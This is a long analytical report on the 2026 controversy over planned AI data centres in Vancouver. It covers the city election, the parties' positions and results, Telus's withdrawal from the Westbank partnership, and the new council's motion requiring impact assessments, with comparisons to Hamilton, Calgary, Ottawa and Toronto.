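Even a crowd of that size would have been only a modest electoral threat to Sim, who had won the 2022 election by about 36,000 votes. Nobody knew how many of the petition's 17,000 signers could vote in Vancouver. The group had a better chance of influencing the council race, where voters choose ten members from a long list and a few thousand votes can decide the last seats. Two days before the rally, Phan Nay (2026) reported in *'We Want a Role'* that one council candidate thought data centres could be a top concern for voters. That depended partly on how clearly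 the parties disagreed about them, and The Tyee found in August that none of the seven main parties had released a full platform.

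## August to October 2026: the data centres in the city election

Council sent M3 back to staff in July, leaving the rezoning to whoever won the election on 17 October. Torin LaRocque told Fishman in August that No AI Vancouver was contacting each candidate to ask where they stood on AI. Daily Hive's *What are Vancouver municipal parties' major campaign promises?* put the number of candidates at 130, including those for school board and park board. Unlike Hamilton's campaigners, the group does not seem to have published the replies, so it is unclear how many candidates answered.

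Opponents also held public meetings. The Georgia Straight's listing for one, *AI Data Centre Town Hall* (2026), invited researchers and residents to a free evening at the Vancouver Japanese Language School on 8 August to share strategies for influencing such projects. COPE ran town halls too. Solomon Yi-Kieran, one of its council candidates, told Fishman the party wanted to teach people how to mobilise.

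COPE's petition against the data centres had passed 8,000 signatures by 10 July and had nearly reached its goal of 10,000 by 27 August, a gain of fewer than 300 a week. The party hosted it on a website named after the slogan "Evict Ken Sim", which made it part of the campaign against the mayor. A petition also gives a party a list of sympathetic people to contact before an election, which may have mattered more to COPE than the number of signatures.

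### What the parties said

Seven parties ran serious campaigns, including three that have had little part in the story so far. Colleen Hardwick, a former councillor, founded TEAM for a Livable Vancouver, which wants residents to have more say in planning. Kareem Allam, once Ken Sim's chief of staff, led the new Vancouver Liberals. Councillor Rebecca Bligh, whom ABC had expelled in early 2025, ran for mayor with another new party, Vote Vancouver.

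Hyslop asked all seven in August about data centres. The table combines their answers with the final list of mayoral candidates:

| Party | Candidate for mayor | Position on data centres in Vancouver |
|---|---|---|
| COPE | None | Moratorium on new AI data centres until rules protect residents and the environment |
| TEAM | Colleen Hardwick | Moratorium while the city plans and writes rules |
| OneCity | None | No ban, but rules to settle where, when and if to build |
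| Greens | Pete Fry | Concerned about land, noise, energy and water, with no official policy yet |
| Vancouver Liberals | Kareem Allam | In favour of Canadian AI data centres, but not on Vancouver's expensive land |
| Vote Vancouver | Rebecca Bligh | Judge each proposal on its merits and expect clear public benefits |
| ABC | Ken Sim | No reply, though Sim had supported the project in May |

No party told Hyslop that it wanted the two data centres built. Bligh's reply left the most room for approval. She wanted efficient buildings that recovered waste heat "where feasible". M3 might have met that standard, given the city's strict draft conditions on heat.

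Allam argued that Canada should not rely entirely on Americans for AI, but thought it defied logic to put a data centre in Mount Pleasant during a housing shortage. The housing objection was weak for M3, where city policy ruled out homes anyway. Besides calling for a moratorium, TEAM promised to replace the official development plan and bring back public hearings for new developments (Hyslop 2026, *Vancouver's Centrist Parties Remain in the Mayoral Race*). The return of hearings would have addressed residents' worry that council might decide M3 without one.

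None of the replies dealt separately with 150 West Georgia, where the zoning already allowed data storage. A candidate could promise to vote against rezoning M3 without saying how to stop the downtown building.

COPE made AI a larger part of its campaign than the other parties did. On 10 September it presented an AI platform at a press conference downtown (Jäger, 2026, *COPE calls for moratorium on AI data centres*). Besides the moratorium, the party wanted politicians and city staff to disclose "significant AI use", with privacy safeguards and penalties for elected officials who broke the rules. Yi-Kieran said that communities would bear the costs of the data centres while "tech bros and CEOs rake in the profits". Councillor Sean Orr, who had been more hesitant in the spring, presented the platform with Yi-Kieran.

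Orr also made fun of Mayor Ken Sim, who had said at the May announcement that he had 11 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, working for him. "We weren't elected to outsource our judgement," Orr said, "no matter how many AI agents Ken Sim uses." Orr acknowledged that Sim had said the agents were not for city work.

The data centres fitted into a wider complaint about how Sim and ABC handled technology. Councillor Lucy Maloney told Dellplain that ABC tended to rush into the "trendiest AI or tech innovations" without guarding against the drawbacks. Her examples included delivery robots, which council had allowed on sidewalks, and Sim's failed attempt to put some of the city's reserves into Bitcoin.

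### The left unites behind Fry

COPE, OneCity and the Greens had agreed in April to limit how many candidates each would run, to avoid splitting the progressive vote, but had not settled on a single candidate for mayor. COPE's Stephanie Allen withdrew on 2 September and OneCity's William Azaroff on 8 September. Both spoke warmly of Fry but, according to Hyslop, did not endorse him, citing election rules.

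This helped Fry but left voters who cared mainly about data centres with an awkward choice. He had voted against sending M3 to a hearing in July and had missed the vote on Maloney's rules. In August the Greens were still consulting on their policy, and it is unclear whether they adopted a formal position on a moratorium before the election. Among the five leading candidates still in the race, only Hardwick belonged to a party that had clearly called for one. She, Allam and Bligh all refused to step aside.

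### The march of 3 October

No AI Vancouver held its next march on Saturday 3 October, two weeks before the vote, as part of what it called an international day of protest against AI. The schedule comes from a notice on the Vancouver Ecosocialists' website, *No AI Vancouver march tomorrow and more before(see below)*. People were to make signs from 10 a.m. in Jonathan Rogers Park, a few blocks from M3, and listen to municipal candidates at noon. The march was to leave at 1 p.m. and reach the Vancouver Art Gallery downtown at 3 p.m. The organisers planned a quiet tent for anyone who needed a break.

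Unlike the earlier marches, this one began in the neighbourhood that the smaller data centre would affect most. The organisers gave candidates an hour to speak before it set off. The notice does not name the speakers, so it is unclear whether they came only from parties that already opposed the project. As with the July rally, there seems to be no published turnout figure or detailed report.

### Other issues in the campaign

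The day before the march, the five leading candidates for mayor spoke to the Greater Vancouver Board of Trade, a business group. They differed mainly over public disorder, the city's rising costs and how to speed up building approvals, according to Daily Hive's *Five candidates for Vancouver mayor lay out plans for residents and businesses* (2026). Sim admitted that some of his decisions had been imperfect and asked for a second term to finish the job, pointing to 100 more police officers and more than 50 mental health workers.

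The parties' promises to the wider public were similar to those they made to business audiences, who would naturally ask about taxes and permits. In late September, Daily Hive found that the promises concentrated on housing, public safety, and jobs and the economy. ABC wanted to ban hard drug use in public spaces. The Greens promised a 24-hour outreach team to replace police on some calls about homelessness and addiction.

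Housing had also gone badly for ABC. In July council voted 10–1 to reject the Villages plan, a housing policy that Sim had introduced in 2023, so most of his own party must have opposed it.

Data centres also came up in the provincial election campaign, which overlapped with the city's. On 11 October, the Canadian Press' *BC Greens say public must have a say* (2026) reported that Emily Lowan, whose provincial Greens still wanted to halt new AI data centres, thought the governing New Democrats' policies on them did not go far enough. The province elected a Conservative government, so there was no general swing that autumn towards the party with the strictest policy.

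### What pollsters asked

No published poll seems to cover Vancouver voters' views on the two data centres, or how much the issue mattered to them compared with housing, taxes or crime. Research Co.'s *1/3 of the Vote Could Suffice in Vancouver’s Mayoral Election* (2026) came closest in timing, with an online survey of likely voters at the start of August, about a week after the third protest. The firm asked about politicians, parties, voting plans and one local policy, the Villages plan.

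In a June survey about their priorities, Board of Trade members said they were worried about slow permits, paperwork, property taxes and conditions on the streets. Their answers are a poor guide to what residents wanted, because the members surveyed were businesses.

National polls show that many Canadians disliked data centres, but they do not show how anyone in Vancouver voted. Angus Reid had asked about data centres near people's homes. A Nanos poll, which Dellplain cites, found that most Canadians opposed government support for building them, but someone could oppose subsidies and still be happy for Telus to build with its own money. People with firm opinions on data centres can also choose a mayor for other reasons.

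### The result

Fry won with 98,494 votes (47.8 per cent). Sim took 67,467 (32.7 per cent), Hardwick 18,105 (8.8 per cent), Allam 10,580 (5.1 per cent) and Bligh 8,681 (4.2 per cent). Turnout rose by seven percentage points to 43 per cent.

In the council race, each voter could choose up to ten candidates. ABC received the most votes in total because it ran nine people, so the average per candidate is a fairer comparison:

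| Party | Candidates | Total votes | Average per candidate | Seats before | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPE | 4 | 276,663 | 69,166 | 1 | 4 |
| Greens | 4 | 262,874 | 65,719 | 1 | 4 |
| OneCity | 5 | 266,520 | 53,304 | 1 | 1 |
| ABC | 9 | 466,248 | 51,805 | 6 | 1 |
| TEAM | 7 | 139,912 | 19,987 | 0 | 0 |
| Vancouver Liberals | 7 | 125,358 | 17,908 | 0 | 0 |
| Vote Vancouver | 6 | 62,687 | 10,448 | 1 | 0 |

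Orr came first with 83,038 votes. Maloney kept her seat, and Yi-Kieran won a seat with 60,361 votes. Mike Klassen, who had proposed the technology hub in July, was the only ABC councillor left.

### Did data centres move votes?

The data centre issue could have decided one or two council seats. Bridget Burns of the Greens won the tenth and last seat by 2,807 votes, and Yi-Kieran finished 5,380 votes ahead of the best-placed losing candidate, a margin equal to about 2.6 per cent of the people who voted. A campaign with hundreds of volunteers and a petition of more than 17,000 signatures might have persuaded that many people, although many of its supporters would have voted for COPE anyway.

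It is much harder to credit the issue with Fry's victory. About 15,500 people, or one voter in 13, would have had to switch from Fry to Sim to change the result. ABC was also in trouble long before Telus announced anything. In a by-election for two council seats in April 2025, CTV News' *2 new councillors elected in chaotic Vancouver byelection* gave Orr and Maloney about 34,000 votes each in the preliminary count, and ABC's two candidates about 9,000 each. Nearly 68,000 people cast ballots, only 15 per cent of voters, and angry people are more likely to turn out for a by-election, but it was still a terrible result for a party that had swept the city in 2022.

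Sim's support also changed little during the campaign. In the August poll by Research Co., he had 30 per cent of decided voters, slightly less than he won in October. Fry had 19 per cent, or only 28 with the shares of Allen and Azaroff added. Most of Fry's other gains probably came from undecided voters and from people who left Allam or Hardwick for the challenger most likely to beat Sim. If these voters had wanted a moratorium above all, Hardwick should have gained support, but she fell from 14 per cent to 9.

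The park board has no say over data centres, so its election provides a rough check on whether the issue cost ABC votes. COPE and the Greens won all seven seats there as well. If the issue had cost ABC many votes, its council candidates should have done worse than its park board candidates, but they did slightly better, averaging about 51,800 votes to 47,800. Sitting councillors are better known, which could hide a small effect. The comparison would also miss voters who rejected every ABC candidate because of data centres.

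The results for individual candidates show little sign of a separate data centre vote. Yi-Kieran, who had campaigned on the issue since the first march, came last of COPE's four council candidates and received slightly fewer votes than the party's park board candidates did on average. Maloney did much better than the rest of OneCity's slate, but Orr also did much better than the rest of COPE's, and both had the advantage of incumbency.

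Klassen kept his seat, which suggests that voters weren't simply punishing supporters of the technology industry. He received 12 per cent fewer votes than in 2022, going by the City of Vancouver's *Official 2022 Vancouver election results* (2022). Lisa Dominato, who had moved to send M3 to a hearing, received 23 per cent fewer and lost her seat. But all of ABC's members had voted the same way on Maloney's rules, so something other than that vote probably explains most of the difference between the two results.

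Whatever voters' reasons, the election ended ABC's majority on council. The party had held seven of the 11 votes, counting the mayor's, and now had one. COPE and OneCity, which both wanted rules in place before any more approvals, had five votes together and needed only one of the five Greens to pass those rules. A moratorium would be harder to pass, because OneCity had not promised one and COPE's four councillors would need at least two more votes.

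## November 2026: Telus withdraws and Westbank carries on

After Daily Hive asked, Telus and Westbank confirmed on Friday 13 November that they were no longer partners. A Telus spokesperson said the company had "decided not to proceed with co-developing" the two Vancouver data centres. Westbank said it was going ahead with both under "a new partnership". The confirmation came six months after the announcement with the federal minister and four weeks after the city election.

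Telus gave no reason, either then or two days later, when its spokesperson Richard Gilhooley replied to Galea and Castaldo. It also did not say when it had made the decision, whether it had signed leases or what leaving would cost. Westbank told BetaKit that it had already chosen its new Canadian partners and would announce them in the coming months. It did not name them or say what they would do or when either building would open. No news report seems to have named them by early December.

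Finding partners for two buildings like these normally takes a while, so if Westbank had already chosen them by 16 November, Telus had probably given notice well before the news came out, possibly before the election. The new council would then be a less likely reason for leaving, though Telus could have expected the election result.

Telus kept its Kamloops expansion and now expected the site to reach 20 MW by the end of 2028. In May it had planned 25 MW there, with the first new capacity opening in 2026. The lower figure could be a cut, an intermediate stage or a different way of measuring. A site whose computers use 20 MW could easily draw 25 MW with cooling and power losses. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 20 MW would run about 10,000 chips, compared with 12,500 at 25 MW.

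Even at 25 MW, Kamloops was a small part of the plan, because the Vancouver sites accounted for about five-sixths of the network's power and chips. Telus said it was considering partners and locations elsewhere in British Columbia and would give details of its strategy in the coming months.

### Victor Dodig's new tests for spending

Telus has not publicly confirmed any explanation for its exit. An unnamed person, whom Galea and Castaldo describe as familiar with the matter, said a lack of local support had made Telus reconsider. Reporters pointed to other possible reasons in developments at the company. Galea and Castaldo mention shifts in its AI investment strategy, Daily Hive mentions the change of chief executive, and BetaKit mentions Telus's growing debt and a share price down nearly 25 per cent since January.

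Darren Entwistle retired at the end of June after 26 years in charge. His successor, Victor Dodig, used to run the bank CIBC. Dodig had sat on Telus's board for three years and joined its management on 1 May, ten days before the announcement. He continued to support data centres in general, although new chief executives often cancel their predecessors' expensive projects. On Telus's second-quarter earnings call (2026), he said the company would invest directly in "sustainable sovereign AI data centers". Telus also listed AI infrastructure among its priorities in its July statement (2026). Blake (2026) reports in *Telus Wants to Shrink Itself and Bet Big on Data Centres* that Dodig told investors in September that a smaller Telus would concentrate on telecoms and data centres.

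Dodig changed how Telus would decide what to build, telling analysts on the earnings call that it would invest only where it expected to earn more than its cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require. Telus's net debt was about 3.5 times its adjusted yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and he wanted that ratio at 3 or lower by the end of 2028. To help reach that target, he cut the dividend by 55 per cent, which he expected to save about $2.7 billion, and stopped buying other companies. On 6 November, a week before the split became public, Telus also set a target of $900 million in yearly savings, as BNN Bloomberg's *Telus targets $900M in annual cost savings* (2026) reported.

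Buying chips for Vancouver would have made the debt target harder to reach. Suppose each chip cost $40,000 to $55,000 in Canadian dollars, a reasonable guess for Nvidia's recent models. Then 63,000 of them would cost $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion, roughly what Telus hoped to save by cutting its dividend. Dodig also mentioned that selling part of the company's wireless tower business for $1.26 billion had lowered the debt ratio by 0.17, which implies yearly earnings of about $7.4 billion. If Telus borrowed the whole cost of the chips, the ratio would rise by

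$2.5 to $3.5 billion ÷ $7.4 billion ≈ 0.3 to 0.5,

enough to cancel most of the planned reduction. The effect by the end of 2028 would have been smaller, though. The downtown building was not due to open until 2029, so Telus could have bought most of the chips after its deadline. M3's 13,000 chips would have added no more than 0.1, and they would have brought in revenue.

Galea and Castaldo also report that Dodig told analysts Telus was looking at data centre "shells", buildings with a secured power supply but no computers inside, and could sell fibre-optic connections to other developers. Westbank was going to provide the shells at M3 and 150 West Georgia, and Telus the chips, so Telus would have been paying for the part of the business that Dodig seemed more willing to leave to others. The unnamed source said that Telus remained open to opportunities at the two sites, and selling connections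 to Westbank's new partners might be one.

This explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because Telus was still expanding its Kamloops data centre and wanted more computing capacity elsewhere. But it already had the Kamloops site and did not need to rent a new one.

A possible sale of the company may also have made the board cautious. On 16 November Telus (2026) confirmed that Québecor, a Quebec telecoms and media group, had proposed to buy it, and said the first offer had come more than four months earlier. Directors weighing a takeover might hesitate to commit billions to new sites, but no published evidence connects the offer to the Vancouver decision.

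### Westbank's finances

Telus also had reason to worry about its landlord. Daily Hive reported that a court had appointed a receiver for another Westbank site, on Alberni Street in downtown Vancouver. A receiver takes control of a property to recover money for its lenders. Developers usually keep each project in a separate company, so a failure at one site does not necessarily affect the others.

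The debt at 150 West Georgia was a more immediate concern. Allied Properties, which had lent Westbank money against the site, was in financial trouble itself. Daily Hive's *Allied REIT seeks leadership change amid $4-billion debt, Westbank loan uncertainty* put Allied's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 at about $870 million, including $44 million in additional expected losses on loans. Allied cut its payments to investors by 90 per cent to free about $126 million a year for its own debts, almost exactly the amount it had once expected to recover from the site in December. It also reported another delay in recovering money tied to a downtown Vancouver project, probably 150 West Georgia.

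A tenant planning to move in three years later would want to know that its landlord could finish the building. Telus's exit could also have caused some of the delay in repayment. A building is easier to sell or borrow against when a large company has agreed to rent it, and Allied and Westbank had been hoping to sell most of the site. Allied may already have known that Telus was leaving when it published its results in late October, about two weeks before the split became public.

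None of the reports on Telus's exit gives Westbank's finances as the reason. Those finances also explain the loss of M3 less well than the loss of the downtown project, since M3 already exists and converting it should cost far less than building a new data centre downtown. If Telus had worried only about Westbank's ability to finish the downtown project, it could have kept M3.

### How much the protests mattered

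Council's July vote had made it nearly impossible to open M3 on time, and the October election made approval less likely. Delay is expensive for a company that sells computing, because customers can go elsewhere. However, the larger power supply at M3 was not due until late 2027, so a delay of a few months at City Hall would mainly have held up the first few megawatts. Westbank had not yet submitted a design for the downtown site, which was nearly four times as large as M3, so council was not the main cause of any delay there.

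The unnamed source's account is the only direct testimony about why Telus left. BetaKit repeats it, crediting The Globe and Mail, and so does not independently confirm it. The source may well have known Telus's reasoning firsthand, but a person close to the company might also prefer blaming local opposition to saying that Telus no longer wanted to pay for the chips.

Westbank carried on, so the opposition had not made the sites unusable for everyone. The opposition probably gave Telus a stronger reason to leave than it gave Westbank, because Westbank controls buildings and land that it cannot move, while Telus could put its computers in Kamloops or look for a city that wanted them.

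Local opposition and Telus's new strategy probably both contributed to the withdrawal. Dodig's tests put every large investment under review, and the prospect of a long fight in Vancouver made these two investments easier to drop. The protests were therefore a likely contributing cause, along with the letters to council and the political delay, but there is too little evidence to call them the main cause or to say that Telus would have stayed without them. If Dodig had already decided against buying tens of thousands of chips, Telus would have needed a different deal with Westbank even without the protests.

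Campaigners were more confident. When the Vancouver Ecosocialists reposted Galea and Castaldo's article, they added that "protest can make a difference still!" *Telus pulls out of AI data centre projects in Vancouver* (Jäger, 2026) reports that Emily Lowan, the provincial Green leader, who had just won a seat in the legislature, also welcomed the exit and said that thousands of people had taken to the streets. The organisers' estimates for the first two marches total 1,500 to 1,900, counting people who attended both twice, so "thousands" is plausible once the later protests are included. Lowan still wanted a provincial moratorium until the new Conservative government had brought in regulation, including a public hearing before any major data centre could go ahead.

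### Power, federal support and the new partners

Telus had presented its first 85 MW from BC Hydro as a supply for all three sites. If Kamloops uses 20 MW, up to 65 MW is left, and neither company has said who controls it. Much of it probably stays with the buildings, since Allied had told its investors about 39 MW for 150 West Georgia, and CBRE was advertising at least 13 MW at M3 long before Telus announced its plan. Those two amounts total at least 52 MW.

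Westbank's new partners could then start with a good deal of power already arranged, while Telus would normally have to enter the province's competition to get power for any large site it added. It is unclear whether a project exempt from the competition keeps its exemption when the company behind it changes.

The federal memorandum was with Telus, and its terms were unfinished. Solomon's office referred questions about the project to Telus and called the memorandum a framework for exploring more computing capacity. That leaves open whether the memorandum still covers Vancouver. Kamloops alone would fall far short of the federal programme's 100 MW threshold, so Telus would need other large sites to qualify on the original terms. Westbank's two sites would meet the threshold with a combined 126 MW. Telus said in May that Westbank was working with the government on the plan, but this gives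 a new partner no clear right to replace Telus.

That place could now be worth more. The latest federal budget set a target of 500 MW of new computing capacity in Canada. Galea and Castaldo explain that Ottawa could support this target by committing to buy capacity at a data centre or by underwriting the debt that pays for one. Either commitment would help Westbank borrow, but Ottawa has not publicly offered it one.

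Telus was responsible for the chips, and it is not publicly known whether the company had ordered any for Vancouver. A new partner could install fewer of them or choose another manufacturer, which would change the power demand and the amount of waste heat. Telus's forecasts for jobs, water savings and heated homes may no longer apply. The rezoning application for M3 remains active because Westbank, not Telus, filed it. A new partner would also have to meet any stricter rules that council adopted. Council was considering such rules by late November, according to MobileSyrup's *Vancouver considering stricter rules, oversight for AI data centres* (2026).

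Westbank says its partners "will meet sovereignty requirements", but it has not said which ones. If the partners turned out to be foreign, the project would lose its main political justification. An American operator in Vancouver could still be ordered to hand over data under the CLOUD Act.

Canadian partners would not remove that risk if they only owned the building and rented the space to an American company. Such tenants are easy to find. BetaKit reports that Meta, Anthropic and Microsoft are all taking up data centre space in Canada. The city has no policy on who rents the computers. Ottawa could make Canadian control a condition of its support, but that would have little effect if the new partners did not want federal money.

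## November and December 2026: the new council asks for impact assessments

On 18 November, five days after news of Telus's exit, Vancouver's new council unanimously passed the central part of the data centre proposal that ABC had voted down in July. OneCity's Lucy Maloney brought the proposal back at the first meeting where the new members debated their own motions. If Mike Klassen, ABC's only remaining councillor, was present, he voted for a measure he had opposed in July.

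Maloney told staff to "urgently develop" a Bulk Data Storage Public Impact Requirement, according to Jäger (2026), in *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks'*. In July she had asked only for a report on how to develop one. Under the requirement, a developer would have to commission a third-party assessment before getting a rezoning or a permit. It would cover:

- water
- greenhouse gas emissions
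- potential air contaminants
- noise and heat
- ways to reduce these effects, including heat recovery
- jobs, compared with other viable industrial uses of the land

Electricity demand and household power bills are missing from the list, and so is the question of who would rent the computers.

The vote did not impose the moratorium COPE had campaigned for, and it changed no by-law. Developers do not have to commission impact assessments until staff have written the requirement and the city has put it into effect. Many of the day's motions would likewise only start staff reports and other policy work, according to Daily Hive's *Vancouver City Council's first 11 motions signal a strong change in direction* (2026). Before the meeting, members withdrew four motions, including one on the city government's own use of AI that ABC had put off in July.

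### Separating AI from ordinary data storage

Solomon Yi-Kieran, one of COPE's new councillors, added an amendment asking staff for a definition that distinguishes AI data centres from other bulk data storage. Without one, the requirement would apply equally to a company with a few racks of office servers and a 100 MW building full of GPUs. Council would also need a definition before it could impose the moratorium COPE wants, which would cover only AI data centres.

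The definition could determine whether M3 needs a public hearing. The hearing is optional only because the city classes data storage as industrial. If the city put AI data centres in a non-industrial category, M3 might conflict with the official development plan, which would make a hearing compulsory. It seems more likely that they would stay industrial and the hearing would remain optional.

The zoning for 150 West Georgia explicitly allows bulk data storage. If council defined that term to exclude AI, Westbank might have to apply for another rezoning. By-laws for individual sites often use definitions from the main zoning by-law, as the City of Vancouver's draft for M3 did. Westbank could object that council approved the use in 2023 and should not redefine it now. Existing uses usually have legal protection when zoning changes, but the downtown site has no data centre yet.

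Staff will have trouble finding a good dividing line. One based on purpose would not reflect noise, since neighbours would hear the same fans whatever the data centre was used for. It would also be hard to enforce, because the same chips can run a chatbot or analyse medical scans. McMaster University, in Hamilton, Ontario, has run into this problem with its own data centre. Gianni Parise, its vice-president of research, said the project was for "analytical science" and not "generative consumer AI", according to CP24's *Hamilton city council rejects one-year pause on AI data centres* (2026).

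Power is easier to measure. By Telus's figures, M3 would draw about 260 watts per square foot, the building at 150 West Georgia about 250, and the Kamloops data centre about 115. A threshold of 150 watts per square foot would cover both Vancouver buildings but exclude Kamloops, despite its 12,500 GPUs. A threshold based on total load, like the 10 MW one in BC Hydro's competition, would cover all three. It would also cover large data centres that have nothing to do with AI, but these make noise and give off heat too. Most of the effects on Maloney's list depend more on how much power a data centre uses than on what its computers are doing.

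### Where this leaves M3

Westbank's application is still open. Council returned it to staff in July, and the city has not rezoned the site or issued a permit for the data centre. On 27 November, *Council attempts to tackle the many unknowns* (Dellplain, 2026) described the next round of public consultation as "on the horizon", but no date was public in early December.

The requirement is meant to apply before any rezoning or permit, so it should cover M3 if it takes effect before council decides. In July, Maloney included a clause that named M3's address and required staff to report back before its rezoning, which removed most of the doubt. It is unclear whether the November version includes that clause. Without it, Westbank could argue that a rule written in 2027 should not apply to drawings the city received in September 2025.

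Even without the rule, council could ask Westbank for an assessment and reject the application if Westbank refused, because no developer has a right to a rezoning. If council rezoned M3 before the requirement was ready, Westbank would still need a development permit, and the city could demand the assessment then. But by then council would already have agreed to a data centre in the building. The assessment might lead to quieter fans or a better cooling system, but it would probably come too late to stop the project.

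The downtown site may have only the permit stage left, and city officials make most permit decisions. They can attach conditions to a project that fits its zoning, but would find it hard to refuse the project for creating too few jobs. The impact assessment requirement is therefore likely to have less force at the downtown site, which is the larger of the two.

It is also unclear when staff will report back. Sean Orr's motion on tenants' rights, on the same agenda, gave them until the end of March 2027, according to Daily Hive. Maloney's word "urgently" suggests a similar or faster timetable, but staff have to write a new land-use definition as well as the requirement.

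If the M3 consultation starts before the impact assessment is done, residents will again comment without figures for noise or daily water use. The first consultation also reached few people. The City of Vancouver counted 1,273 views of the M3 web page by 13 May, two days after Telus announced its plan, and only three submissions during the two-week question period. Many more people have heard of the project now, so it would be a waste to consult them before there is an assessment.

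There is good reason to wait until Westbank's new partners choose the machines and the cooling system, because any estimate of M3's noise, heat and water use before then will rest on guesses. The delay would hurt Westbank most, since it can't use the building as it planned until council decides.

### Maloney's case and the industry's

Maloney argued that data centres use more resources than many other industrial businesses, put more strain on public infrastructure and employ fewer people. She called the growth of huge data centres in the United States and elsewhere a cautionary tale. In August she had told Dellplain that asking staff for rules was "not anti-business or anti-tech".

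Maloney's point about jobs applies well to M3, which might have about 70 permanent jobs, whereas light industry in the same space might employ 100 to 200 people. Her point about infrastructure is weaker there because staff had concluded that M3 needed no larger water main or sewer. She also said that host communities often gain much less from data centres than investors do. That is true of many businesses, and it doesn't show whether Vancouver would be better off with a different use of the land.

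Kris Krüg, executive director of the BC AI Ecosystem Association, an industry group, also spoke at the meeting. He said residents' concerns were "legitimate" but so were the possibilities, such as new companies and new science. According to Jäger, Krüg wanted council to judge new infrastructure by whether its harm is tolerable and whether residents share in the gains.

Krüg argued for building on the grounds that people will need somewhere to get their AI "tokens", the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and that most of the computing now happens elsewhere, "on someone else's terms". He wanted Vancouver to invest in clean, local computing instead of copying Silicon Valley or the "neo-cloud" companies, which rent out AI chips. His argument gave little support to the original project. Telus had planned to buy chips and sell time on them, much like a neo-cloud company, although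 the owner would have been Canadian.

The assessment would help council apply Krüg's test of harm, but it would help less with his test of returns because it covers jobs but not money. The city's development levies don't guarantee a financial return either. Staff expected the project to pay none, even though M3's 13,000 chips might have cost $520 million to $715 million, at the $40,000 to $55,000 each assumed earlier. A charge per megawatt would suit data centres better, if the city found a legal way to impose one.

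In July Maloney had asked staff to look into larger community contributions from data centres that need a rezoning. It is unclear whether the November motion included that request. Even if it did, the request would not affect the downtown project at 150 West Georgia unless that project needed another rezoning.

M3's waste heat is the most concrete benefit on offer. The draft conditions required Westbank to estimate the cost of the heat from running costs alone, excluding equipment. If the city could buy the heat at about that estimated cost, customers of its heating network might benefit.

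Public ownership would give residents a more direct share, but it is expensive. Even a 1 MW data centre would need about 500 chips, at 2 kilowatts per chip. Those chips would cost $20 million to $28 million, not including the building and cooling, and the city would have to replace them every few years. Council would be using taxpayers' money to take the same risk that Telus seemed reluctant to take.

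### How much an assessment could do

Maloney kept the arrangement in which the developer hires the assessor. Developers already pay for many of the technical studies that cities rely on. Engineers can lose their licences for dishonest work, so they are less likely to lie than to choose assumptions that favour the developer.

Greenhouse gases are a good example. BC Hydro's usual mix emits something like 10 to 15 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh, so M3's 228,000 MWh a year would produce roughly 3,000 tonnes. A modern gas plant emits about 370 kilograms per MWh. If one had to run to meet the extra demand, the total would be

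228,000 MWh × 0.37 tonnes ≈ 84,000 tonnes,

or nearly 30 times as much. An honest assessor could defend either method, and a developer would naturally prefer the first. Staff could prevent most of this by fixing the methods in advance. They could also choose the assessor themselves and send the developer the bill.

As Jäger describes the requirement, the assessor must address each effect, but it also seems that a bad result would not stop a project. The city's draft conditions for M3's waste heat were much stricter. Westbank's study had to show when the heat would be available and at what temperature, what recovering it would cost, and who would maintain the equipment. An unsatisfactory study would have blocked the rezoning.

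Staff could treat noise and water the same way, by setting a maximum sound level at the nearest bedroom window and a maximum number of litres a day. These limits would need checking once the building was running, because the equipment might change after the assessment. The business licence that Maloney proposed in July would have helped with this, but it is unclear whether the November motion kept it.

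The comparison of jobs also needs some revision. "Other viable industrial uses" makes sense for M3, which is on industrial land, but makes little sense for 150 West Georgia, which is zoned for a commercial building and is more naturally compared with offices or a hotel. The word "viable" would also let a developer argue that no manufacturer wants the space.

None of this would give the city control over electricity supply or rates. Provinces have stronger tools. In August, Dellplain reported that Ontario had introduced an "AI data centre playbook" favouring companies that pay the full cost of their electricity. Vancouver residents worried mainly about their power bills will get more from lobbying the province than from Maloney's requirement.

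### What other cities have done

Hamilton, whose campaigners had encouraged those in Vancouver, came closest to a pause. Its council backed a one-year moratorium in June but rejected it 10–6 on 15 July, the day ABC voted down Maloney's first motion. Several councillors feared it would drive investment away from a city whose industry was already struggling. Mayor Andrea Horwath said the moratorium would "hold back Hamilton".

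The vote followed a long private meeting with the city's lawyers. Several councillors said afterwards that the moratorium was open to legal challenge. Some opponents of the moratorium also worried about its effect on smaller data centres with a research component, such as McMaster's. That argument was weaker because, according to CP24, the lawyers had advised that McMaster's project would be exempt. The project was also not very small, since its second phase would draw 25 to 30 MW, about the same as M3, although McMaster planned to include public research and to limit private users to start-ups and small and medium-sized businesses.

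Nrinder Nann, the councillor behind the moratorium, said that Hamilton's zoning had never considered AI data centres as a land use. Yi-Kieran's amendment is meant to fill the same gap in Vancouver. "Good projects do not need to be afraid of good rules," Nann said. Hamilton's staff are still studying the issue, so the two cities ended up in a similar position despite their opposite votes.

Calgary's council voted 13–2 on 17 November, the day before Vancouver's vote, to explore new rules for data centres. Calgary Dispatch's *Calgary council votes 13–2 to pursue data-centre rules, stops short of moratorium* (2026) reported that staff would consider changing the land-use by-law so that council could temporarily stop applications in new or fast-growing industries. The idea of a temporary pause will go to a public hearing, according to Global News' *Calgary to explore new rules for data centres*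 (2026). Calgary also has a problem similar to Vancouver's with M3. A rezoning application for a large data centre in the northeast is already under review, and council has not decided whether new rules would apply to it.

The City of Ottawa's approach is the most like Vancouver's. Its council asked staff for a framework for assessing data centres, with findings due in early 2027, according to CTV News' *City of Ottawa to develop framework to assess data centre proposals*. Until then, staff must tell council about any application for a hyperscale data centre. Vancouver could adopt a similar rule for 150 West Georgia, since officials might otherwise receive a permit application there without councillors hearing about it.

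| City | Latest step | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Hamilton | Rejected a one-year pause, 10–6 | Staff study continues |
| Calgary | Voted 13–2 to explore rules and a power to pause | Staff options and a public hearing |
| Vancouver | Voted unanimously to develop an assessment requirement | Staff write the requirement and a definition |
| Ottawa | Asked staff for an assessment framework | Findings in early 2027 |
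| Toronto | Councillor proposed a pause of at least one year | Council debate in the week of 7 December |

None of the five had a pause in force in early December. A pause would add little at M3, because council can decline to rezone it. It would matter more downtown, where Westbank may need only permits, but a legal challenge also seems most likely there, because the pause might block a use that the zoning already allows.

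Toronto was the next to decide whether to pause large data centres. Alejandra Bravo, a councillor close to Mayor Olivia Chow, proposed the pause for the parts of the city where she thought developers were most likely to build (Omstead, 2026, *Toronto council to consider moratorium on data centres*).
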